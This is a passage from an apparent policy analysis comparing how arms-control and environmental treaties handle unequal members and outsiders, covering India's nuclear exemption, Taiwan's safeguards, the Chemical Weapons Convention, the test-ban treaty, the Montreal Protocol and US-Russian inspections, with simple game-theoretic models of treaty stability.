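Other gains have taken much longer. In July 2026 Australia agreed to sell India uranium, 12 years after the two countries reached a nuclear agreement. Dutta (2026), in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*, attributes exporters' traditional caution to India's absence from the NPT. American companies had hoped to sell India reactors but have yet to complete one under the deal, partly because a 2010 Indian law could make suppliers pay for accidents. In August 2026 India was still only planning to open its tightly guarded nuclear sector to private and foreign investors, according to The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026).

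India, which refused to join the NPT, has better terms in some respects than states that joined. Japan's nuclear agreements with Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, both NPT parties, prohibit them from enriching or reprocessing the material the agreements cover. Its agreement with India permits reprocessing, and enrichment up to 20 per cent. The Emirates also promised the United States in 2009 not to enrich or reprocess at all. Suppliers had practical reasons for the difference, since India already had both technologies and would not have given them up, while the Emirates were starting from nothing.

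### Was it a good bargain?

Supporters of the exemption argued that India had nuclear weapons and was not going to give them up, so keeping it out of nuclear trade achieved little. The deal at least put more of its plants under inspection and committed it to following the export rules.

Outsiders learn little about India's arsenal from the extra inspections, because India can make plutonium for weapons in its uninspected reactors. Civilian inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states are limited in the same way. Inspectors can still verify that India uses imported fuel only where it promised to, which matters to the exporters.

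The export commitments seem more valuable. In the 1980s and 1990s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Those sales did far more damage to the treaty than an uninspected power reactor in India could. But India already had a better export record than Pakistan before 2005, so it is hard to tell how much the deal changed its behaviour.

Shahwana Binte Sohail argues against the exemption in an analysis for CISS, a research institute in Islamabad. She contends that India can run one nuclear programme under inspection and another outside it, and that imported uranium frees domestic uranium for the second. Suppose India mined 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its inspected reactors used 300. If imports replaced those 300 tonnes, all 400 mined tonnes could go to uninspected reactors. India would not have broken any agreement, and inspectors would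 be able to account for every imported tonne.

This reasoning is correct, but it probably overstates what the imports did for India's arsenal. The IAEA treats ten tonnes of natural uranium as roughly enough raw material for one bomb, and even a small Indian power reactor uses several times that in a year. India could therefore have made many more weapons from its own uranium by running one or two fewer reactors. The exemption let India avoid choosing between weapons and electricity, which helped its weapons programme, but less than supplying the material would have.

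Sohail's argument is stronger on fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. India kept its breeders out of the separation plan. According to the Free Press Journal's *India Deepens Nuclear Science Cooperation With Global South As 'Vishwa Bandhu'* (2026), India told the UN General Assembly in October 2026 that the one at Kalpakkam had achieved criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction. India presents the reactor as part of its peaceful programme. If it is, the only obvious reasons to keep inspectors out are to protect India's technology or to keep the option of using the plutonium for weapons.

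The exemption's greatest weakness may be that it named a country instead of setting conditions. A rule could have offered trade to any non-party that opened a certain share of its plants to inspection, stopped testing and kept a clean export record for a number of years. Pakistan would then have known what it had to do, and suppliers could have refused to trade with it until it did. Instead, Pakistan can point out that another state outside the NPT got an exemption that Pakistan has no way to qualify for, and ask for the same.

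Pakistan has in practice obtained reactors by a separate route, through China. China joined the Suppliers Group in 2004 and went on to sell Pakistan more reactors, saying that an earlier agreement between the two countries covered them. The United States and others doubted this but could not stop the sales. The outcome resembles India's in that the reactors are under safeguards, but the group never approved the sales.

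### The bid to join the Suppliers Group

India applied to join the Suppliers Group in 2016 and was still outside it in 2026. Any of the group's 48 members can block an applicant. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, the members again failed to reach consensus on India in 2025. In June 2026 Slovakia restated its support during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, as reported in India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

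China is the main obstacle to India's admission. Its official position is that the group has never admitted a state that had not signed the NPT, but Argentina joined the group in 1994, a year before it joined the treaty, and Brazil joined in 1996, two years before it did. Unlike India, though, both had already accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. China has also reportedly argued in private that if India gets in, Pakistan should too. Pakistan says its record on nuclear safety and security qualifies it for membership.

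Since India can already trade, membership would mainly give it status and influence. India would help write the rules it now follows and could veto Pakistan's admission. In late 2016 Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, circulated a draft list of commitments that any applicant outside the NPT would have to make, including one not to block another such applicant. The idea was sensible, but the members did not agree on it. India thought its record entitled it to separate treatment, and some other governments thought the conditions were too easy to meet.

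### Taiwan, an outsider that inspectors can visit

India has a vote in the IAEA and keeps much of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors, while Taiwan has its whole programme inspected without having a vote.

The government in Taipei, which calls itself the Republic of China, was an early member of the IAEA and ratified the NPT in January 1970. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. On 9 December the IAEA's Board decided that only Beijing could represent China in the Agency. Beijing did not take up membership until 1984, so for twelve years China had no representative there.

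By December 1971 Taiwan had not concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA could no longer sign one with it as a state. Inspections continued under two item-specific agreements. One, from 1969, covered a Canadian research reactor. The other, between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA, had entered into force three days before the Board's decision. The IAEA still applies these agreements but treats its relations with the authorities in Taiwan as non-governmental.

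Item-specific agreements left large gaps in India because it built so many plants itself. In Taiwan, the United States supplied the power reactors and their fuel, so safeguards attached to American goods covered nearly everything there. The IAEA also applies the measures of the Additional Protocol in Taiwan. It leaves Taiwan out of its published count of states with safeguards agreements but adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote.

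Taiwan has also accepted a ban on enrichment and reprocessing in its territory, which most NPT parties have not. The ban is part of a nuclear agreement with the United States that has been in force since 2014. The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, and the agreement was concluded by the nominally private offices through which the two now deal with each other. Hiroshima Prefecture notes that the United States did not get such a ban in the other agreements it made after the one with the Emirates, such as its 2014 agreement with Vietnam.

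Taiwan worked secretly on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s despite inspections. Inspectors raised questions about its research reactor, but the IAEA could not have suspended Taiwan's membership rights, because Taiwan had none. American pressure stopped the programme in 1977 and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on Washington for reactor fuel and for its defence.

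The arrangement has lasted because all the governments involved can accept it. Taipei gets nuclear fuel and a way to show that it has no weapons programme. Beijing does not want a nuclear-armed Taiwan, and inspections on a non-governmental basis do not imply that Taiwan is a state. But Taiwan has no delegate to respond if the Board discusses its case, and no vote on the rules its plants must follow.

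An inspection arrangement like Taiwan's would be much harder to set up today. The IAEA relies on agreements it signed while it still recognised the government in Taipei, but a new inspectorate would need a form of signature that both Beijing and Taipei could accept. The old agreements will be needed for decades because, although Taiwan shut down its last operating power reactor in May 2025, inspectors will still have to keep track of the plutonium in its spent fuel.

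## How have other treaties handled unequal members and outsiders?

India objected to the NPT's two classes of state but joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for every party on the same terms. India ratified the convention in 1996, admitted the next year that it had a stockpile, and finished destroying it under inspection in 2009. Chemical weapons mattered far less to India than nuclear ones, so equal rules cannot fully explain why it joined. The NPT's two classes are only one way to divide duties, and negotiators chose others for chemical weapons, nuclear tests, the ozone layer and the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow.

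### Chemical weapons: one ban, uneven inspection

Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire or keep chemical weapons (Article I, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*). The convention has been in force since April 1997 and has 193 parties. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it.

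Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, how much inspection a party receives depends on whether it has chemical weapons or a chemical industry. Eight parties declared stockpiles and had to destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Parties with a chemical industry must declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of those plants. A country with neither weapons nor industry receives little inspection.

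The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by the risk they pose. The same lists determine what parties may trade with outsiders, as OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar explain in their chapter *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| Schedule | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | Banned since April 2000, with exceptions such as retail goods |
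| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Allowed if the importing state certifies the end use and promises not to pass the chemicals on |

The convention's Verification Annex limits routine inspections of plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals or unlisted organic ones. Each year a party can receive three such inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of plants it has declared, with a ceiling of 20 inspections in total. A country with 100 plants can therefore receive eight inspections, and a country with 1,000 can receive 20. A plant in the first country is up to four times as likely to be inspected as one in the second. The ceiling favours the largest chemical industries and is hard to justify by risk.

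The parties with the largest stockpiles also received some leniency. The last possible deadline for destroying them was April 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, and neither lost any rights for being late. Both kept destroying weapons under inspection after the deadline, so the other parties were tolerating technical delays more than cheating.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. This gives small states the same formal power as large ones, but no state has ever used it.

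### A council for parties only

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council has 41 seats, all reserved for parties to the convention, whereas states outside the NPT can sit on the IAEA's Board. *Article VIII* gives ten seats to Western European and other states, nine each to Africa and Asia, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, and five to Eastern Europe. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions.

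The drafters avoided two of the IAEA's problems. Regional groups judge the size of an industry from "internationally reported and published data", so they do not have to argue about who is most advanced. Every party also has a right to serve in rotation, and the parties "located in" a region choose its members. That wording should keep any party from being left without a region, as a dozen IAEA members are.

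A large industry does not guarantee a state a seat on the Council. Russia, for example, failed to win re-election in November 2023. Substantive decisions need the votes of two-thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes, and no state has a veto.

Only citizens of parties can be inspectors or other professional or clerical staff, so non-parties lose jobs as well as seats. This would be a small penalty for Egypt or Israel today, but it was a larger one for the United States in 1997. The convention needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect, and it reached that number before either the United States or Russia had ratified. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect, in time to take part from the beginning. Its government had supported the convention for years, so the deadline probably affected when it ratified more than whether it did.

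### Syria's suspended vote

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared a stockpile and gave it up for destruction, but kept some weapons back. In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made and stored them, and to settle the open questions about its original declaration, but Syria did none of this.

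On 21 April 2021 the conference of all parties suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Loses Chemical Weapons Watchdog Voting Rights After Poison Gas Findings* (2021). Russia and Iran voted against but could not block the decision. It was the first such suspension since the OPCW began work in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

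The OPCW's 2021 decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, took away Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office. Syria remained a member, because Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention rules out expulsion, and it still had to accept inspections. The ban on expulsion is sensible, since expelling a state that cheats would free it from the rules it is breaking.

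The suspension had little visible effect on President Bashar Assad's government. The OPCW (2023) announced that in November 2023 the parties found that Syria still had chemical weapons and agreed on measures to restrict chemical transfers to it. Real cooperation began only after Assad fell in December 2024, when the new government let inspectors into sites and archives that its predecessor had kept closed.

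Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once the OPCW's Director-General reported that it had done everything asked of it. In November 2025, the parties instead let the Council decide in light of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). By late June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised were still unresolved, according to Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors. Syria still had weapons to destroy. It had added munitions and storage sites to its declaration in June, Abdulghany notes, and the same day the Council restored its rights, it also adopted a plan for verifying the destruction of weapons at Al-Qutayfah.

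It would have been odd to keep punishing a government that was revealing what the previous one had hidden. But members replaced a clear condition with a judgement about progress, so another suspended state could now ask for the same flexibility, regardless of the decision's wording on precedent.

### The test ban: nine states hold up the rest

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every party from carrying out nuclear explosions, whether or not it has nuclear weapons. This equal duty affects states unequally. States had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). A state with data from so many tests can maintain its weapons without further testing more easily than one that has barely begun.

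The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations in Geneva and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, Russia and China did not want to be bound unless India, Pakistan and Israel were bound too. India objected to the list because it made the treaty depend on India's consent, and blocked agreement in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority.

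Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified, according to the tables in the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The CTBTO is the treaty's future organisation, which already exists in provisional form. The nine missing states are:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed but not ratified
- India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have never signed.

Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021) listed only eight missing states. The list has since grown because Russia, which had ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. None of the 44 has ratified since Indonesia in February 2012. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, as LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) reported, but it is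 not one of the 44, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to taking effect.

Meanwhile, the CTBTO has built most of the monitoring network. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, which detect vibrations, underwater and very low-pitched sound, and radioactive particles and gases. At the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified. All states that have signed the treaty sit on the commission that directs this work. The United States, China and Russia therefore help govern the verification system of a treaty they have not ratified, much as India helps govern the IAEA.

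Unequal membership seems useful in the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network. China and the United States have not ratified the treaty, but both host stations, and the CTBTO certified another Chinese station in 2025. If only states that had ratified could take part, the network would have gaps in some of the places where a test is most likely.

The CTBTO cannot carry out on-site inspections, however, until the treaty is in force. A party will then be able to request one, but 30 of the 51 members of an executive council, which does not exist yet, would have to approve it. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, says the monitoring data are inconclusive. Inspectors might have settled the question, but only if a government had requested them soon after the event, and the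 accusation became public more than five years later.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. This rule was meant to stop any country with nuclear technology from staying outside while others gave up testing, but in practice it has let each of the 44 keep the treaty out of force for everyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect without several important states, and most of them joined later.

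### Ozone: later deadlines, then the same rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had produced most of these chemicals. Governments of poorer countries worried that a ban would make refrigeration too expensive just as their people were starting to buy refrigerators.

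Article 5 of the protocol therefore gives developing countries more time. To qualify, a country's yearly consumption of the main controlled chemicals had to be below 0.3 kg per person. The protocol defines consumption as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The two groups had different timetables for CFCs, but both ended at zero.

| Limit on CFC consumption | Developed countries | Developing countries |
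|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–1997 |
| Freeze at the baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Cut by half | – | 2005 |
| Cut by 75 per cent | 1994 | – |
| Cut by 85 per cent | – | 2007 |
| Full phase-out, apart from small exemptions | 1996 | 2010 |

The later baseline was a concession that let developing countries increase their use of CFCs for another decade. From the start, the difference between the groups was due to end in 2010 unless the parties agreed to extend it. The NPT sets no such end date for its two classes, which continue unless the parties agree to end them.

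The parties also agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that runs it. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority within each group, so neither group can impose terms on the other. For example, a proposal supported by all seven developed countries but only three developing ones would fail, even though ten of 14 votes is more than two-thirds.

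Article 5 recognises that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the promised help. A country that cannot meet a deadline because the help was inadequate can notify the other parties, who must consider what to do before starting a non-compliance case. This gives donors a reason to pay, though it could also give a reluctant government an excuse for missing deadlines.

The Montreal Protocol's division into developed and developing countries did not fit every member. Russia was on the developed countries' timetable and announced in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The other parties accepted a later plan, and foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories. Malta and Romania asked to leave the list of developing countries around the time they joined the European Union. But no rule removes a country from the list as it grows richer, and China is still on it.

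The gap between deadlines is longer for newer chemicals, and the duties converge slowly and only in part. Under the 2016 Kigali Amendment, developed countries have until 2036 to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate, by 85 per cent. China and most other developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80 per cent. India and several other hot or oil-producing countries have until 2047 to reach 85 per cent.

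Article 4 restricts trade with outsiders. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. They also had to restrict imports of some products that contained the chemicals. A non-party could keep trading without these limits if the parties found that it was obeying the protocol's rules and had reported its data.

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. The treaty succeeded partly because a few companies made most CFCs and soon had substitutes to sell, conditions that other treaties may lack.

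The Montreal Protocol has no international inspectors and relies on each government's own figures. In 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

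### Washington and Moscow inspect each other

Unlike most treaty partners, the United States and the Soviet Union were equals, and they inspected each other directly. Their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

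The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and more than two-thirds were Soviet. Equal limits can thus require one side to give up more than the other. Moscow accepted this because the American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory, while the Soviet ones could not reach the United States.

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Each had to grant the same access it demanded, which discouraged both weak rules and unreasonable ones.

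Reciprocity also meant that there was no inspectorate to carry on when relations broke down. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, and the United States responded by withholding information. The two countries had a joint commission for discussing problems, but nobody could outvote either one or rule on who was right.

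Other countries gained from the cuts but had little say in them. They received summary figures, had no seat on the commission and could not send inspectors. Five American allies that hosted intermediate-range missiles, including Britain and West Germany, still had to accept inspections, and signed a separate agreement to let Soviet inspectors visit the bases.

The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, did not limit China, Britain or France. For decades this hardly mattered to Washington and Moscow because their own arsenals were so much larger, but it began to matter as China built up its forces. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 mainly over alleged Russian violations, but American officials also complained that the treaty did not restrain China.

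New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries informally keep to the main limits for another year. President Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the offer did not include verification. After the treaty expired, Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

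Trump wants a new treaty, and American officials have said arms control should cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Liang reports that China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage" and said the United States and Russia should make cuts first. China's position is self-serving but understandable. A treaty built on equal limits has no obvious number for a country with far fewer weapons. Limits at the American level would encourage China to build more, and a lower limit for China alone would create unequal classes of members, as the NPT does.

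### Who inspects whom, and how closely

Two short analyses from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, written in 2026 to draw lessons for AI, compare such arrangements across many treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 agreements from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and used inspectors from an international organisation 5 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation 47 per cent of the time.

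The reason is partly practical. Two states need only two sets of inspection rights, one in each direction, but 193 states inspecting one another would need more than 37,000. An international body is also harder to accuse of serving a rival. Still, multilateral treaties used inspectors from such bodies less than half the time, so the IAEA and the OPCW are less typical than their fame suggests.

International inspectorates used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seismic stations, eight to nine times as often as parties inspecting each other did. By contrast, all ten clauses that protected a state's own means of surveillance, such as satellites, were in bilateral treaties. Both superpowers had satellites, so these clauses helped them equally. In a treaty with a hundred or more members, relying on national surveillance would give a few states most of the information. A shared network like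 the test-ban treaty's reduces that advantage.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for how intensive their verification was. They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, followed by whether inspections were automatic and how many stages of a weapon's life they covered. The right-hand column below adds who does the checking.

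| Agreement | Score | Who checks whom |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.7 | The two sides, each other |
| New START (2010) | 56.8 | The two sides, each other |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 53.7 | The two sides, each other |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.8 | The IAEA, Iran |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 36.5 | Members, by flying over each other |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.8 | No inspectorate |
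| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.4 | Certain members, all stations |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | 13.8 | Members, by observing each other |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with large exceptions. Biological weapons could kill millions of people, yet the treaty covering them scored near the bottom. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains these exceptions better than danger does. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", in which both sides want strict inspection and can insist on it.

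The first three agreements were symmetric, but the fourth, the 2015 Iran deal, was not. Only Iran accepted inspections, and in return the other governments lifted sanctions. Close inspection therefore seems possible between unequal states if the inspected state gets something it values. However, this deal did not last either, as the United States left it in 2018.

The scores are also based on the treaties' written terms, so New START would score just as highly for years when no on-site inspections took place. The ranking depends partly on the chosen weights, which is why Wan and colleagues built a tool that lets readers change them. The analyses help compare designs, but they cannot show which designs made states comply.

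### The four designs compared

| Treaty | Class rules | Governing body | Treatment of outsiders | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | One ban for all; inspection depends on weapons and industry held | 41 parties, chosen by region and industry | No seat or jobs; no trade in Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals | 193 parties; all stockpiles declared by 2023 destroyed, but in June 2026 Syria declared hidden munitions that still had to be destroyed |
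| Test-ban treaty | Equal duties; 44 named states must ratify | All signatories for now; a 51-seat council once in force | States that have only signed take part fully; non-signatories have no seat | Not in force; monitoring works, but on-site inspections are impossible |
| Montreal Protocol | Later deadlines for developing countries, with converging duties | All parties; the fund's committee is split seven and seven | Trade limits, unless they meet the rules anyway | Every UN member has joined; about 99 per cent of ozone-depleting chemicals phased out |
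| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties | Equal limits and reciprocal inspections | The two parties, through joint commissions | No limits, no seat and little information | Large cuts; inspections ended in 2020 and the last treaty expired in 2026 |

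## Does unequal treatment weaken a regime?

Unequal duties need not ruin a treaty. The NPT divides its members into two classes, and almost every state still belongs to it. New START expired in February 2026 even though it treated its two members identically. But unequal treatment could lead governments to stay out of a treaty, cheat, refuse stronger inspections or leave, and its effect seems to differ between these four decisions.

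### Why states stay out of treaties that benefit them

There is no world government to force states to keep their promises, so a treaty has to be worth keeping for each member. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) applied this condition to pollution treaties and concluded that usually only a few states join, especially when cooperation would bring the largest gains.

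A hypothetical example shows why. Ten states each decide whether to comply with a treaty. Complying lowers a state's payoff by 3.5, but each state that complies raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. A state acting alone would lose 2.5 by complying, so without a treaty no state does.

Suppose that the members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group. If *k* states are members, one member's compliance is worth *k* to the group and costs 3.5, so the group complies only when it has at least four members. The payoffs are then:

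member's payoff = *k* − 3.5

outsider's payoff = *k*

With four members, each member gets 0.5. If one left, the remaining three would lose more from complying than they gained, so they would stop and everyone would get nothing. So no member leaves. An outsider gets 4 without complying and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member, so no outsider joins.

In a treaty with five members, each member gets 1.5. If one leaves, the other four continue to comply and the leaver gets 4, so a treaty of five is unstable, as is every larger one. The ten states end up with a total of 26, compared with 65 if all of them had complied.

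Two rival treaties would not help much. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett's result also holds for two agreements when there are many countries.

Foresight does more to keep a coalition together. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* models governments that predict how others will respond to their decisions. In its example, eight such states could hold together. If one left, each of the other seven would see that it could also do better outside, and departures would continue until four members remained. The first state to leave would end up with a payoff of 4, less than the 4.5 it had as a member.

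Members can also penalize states that stay outside, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade limits. A state that leaves a ten-member treaty saves 3.5 but loses the benefit of 1 from its own compliance, a net gain of 2.5. If outsiders face a penalty of 2.5, the state gets 6.5 either way and has no reason to leave. A larger penalty gives it a reason to stay.

A treaty can be stable once everyone has joined but very hard to start, because the penalty for staying out may be weak when there are few members. If the penalty is lost trade with members, worth 0.3 per member, an outsider facing eight members loses 2.4 and still prefers to stay out. An outsider facing nine loses 2.7 and joins.

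### When compliance costs one state more

If one state's cost rises from 3.5 to 6, it gains 5 by leaving, so a penalty of 2.5 no longer keeps it in. The other states can double the penalty, pay that state to join, or give it lighter duties. "Half duties" in the table means the state bears a cost of 3 and provides a benefit of 0.5 to everyone.

| Arrangement | Payoff of the high-cost state | Payoff of each other state |
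|---|---|---|
| It stays out and pays a penalty of 2.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| It joins because the penalty is 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| It joins for 0.25 from each of the others, with a penalty of 2.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| It joins with half duties, with a penalty of 2.5 | 6.5 | 6 |

The penalty has to rise slightly in the third arrangement because the nine paying states would otherwise be tempted to leave too. All three ways of bringing the state in are better for the other nine than leaving it out. The double penalty is best for them, but only if imposing it on a state that may be powerful places little burden on them.

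In this model, unequal duties strengthen the treaty. But the model leaves out resentment, because it assumes each state considers only its own costs and benefits. Suppose resentment of the exemption makes membership worth 0.3 less to each of the other nine states. The penalty needed to keep them in then rises from 2.5 to 2.8. If the loss exceeds 0.5, they would rather have the tenth state stay out. Much of the dispute over unequal treaties is about how large this loss is, and only evidence from real treaties can settle it.

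Nuclear weapons also fit the example only loosely. A government considering a bomb worries more about a few rivals than about the average member, and if one of those rivals threatens to attack, giving up the option of a bomb can become much more dangerous within weeks.

### Has the NPT prevented weapons programmes?

Hardly any members of the NPT have built nuclear weapons, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, all have them. That comparison is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because states that did not want weapons had less reason to refuse to join.

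Suppose 170 of 180 states have no interest in nuclear weapons, and all 170 join the treaty. Of the ten that want them, five join and five stay out, but all ten start a weapons programme. About 3 per cent of members then have a programme, compared with 100 per cent of non-members, even though the treaty has changed nothing.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each government's record on other treaties to estimate its willingness to accept such commitments, then adjusted for that willingness when comparing NPT members with nonmembers. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They suggest that the treaty works partly by giving governments information about one another, which makes cheating riskier, and partly through domestic politics.

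The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of willingness. A government may sign many treaties and still want a bomb because of one dangerous neighbour. South Africa presents a further difficulty because it dismantled its weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so joining confirmed a decision it had already made.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 13 quantitative studies of the treaty's effect on proliferation, with varying results, and asks whether statistics can measure that effect at all. The doubt is reasonable, because almost every state has joined the treaty and few have ever tried to build a bomb. A companion CSIS article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, observes that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to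 the treaty and its safeguards. This is encouraging, but most members might have abstained even without the treaty.

Even a perfect estimate of the NPT's effect would not isolate the effect of its two classes of member, because there is no NPT that treats all members alike to compare it with. The nearest substitute is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same ban to every member and has only two more parties than the NPT. Its members include India and Pakistan, which have not joined the NPT, and this suggests that unequal treatment may keep a few states out.

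Egypt is a clearer case of harm. It joined the NPT but has refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention because, it says, Israel remains outside the NPT. An inequality in one treaty has therefore kept a state out of another. Egypt may also have other motives, and the link with Israel is the most respectable one to state in public.

### Privileged states as enforcers

The example left out who imposes the penalty. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the NPT needed its most privileged members to do this. The United States and the Soviet Union had seen new nuclear powers disrupt their alliances, as France did within NATO and China did in the communist bloc, so they colluded to stop other states, including their own allies, from getting the bomb. They could coerce a few states only because most complied voluntarily in return for benefits.

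Coe and Vaynman tested this against the history of the treaty's negotiation and a dataset of how the two superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. The reactions fitted their theory, which implies that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. Their data are better evidence of whether the superpowers acted together than of what the pressured states would have done without that pressure.

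The historian Leopoldo Nuti raises a different objection in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. He thinks Coe and Vaynman overlook the wider Cold War, in which the Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed West Germany and both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe once they could destroy each other. If he is right, the superpowers' cooperation depended on circumstances that a new treaty could not easily reproduce.

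During the Cold War, a state that refused to join the NPT could play one superpower off against the other. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland find in *A subtle call to greatness* that the end of this rivalry "supercharged" American efforts against proliferation instead of undercutting them. South Africa, France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined the treaty between 1991 and 1998.

The treaty's two classes were the same in 1998 as in 1985, so they cannot explain why these states changed their minds. But two members of the privileged class, the United States and Russia, were cutting their arsenals fast in the 1990s. Some governments may have joined partly because the promise to disarm looked more credible, though the timing fits both accounts.

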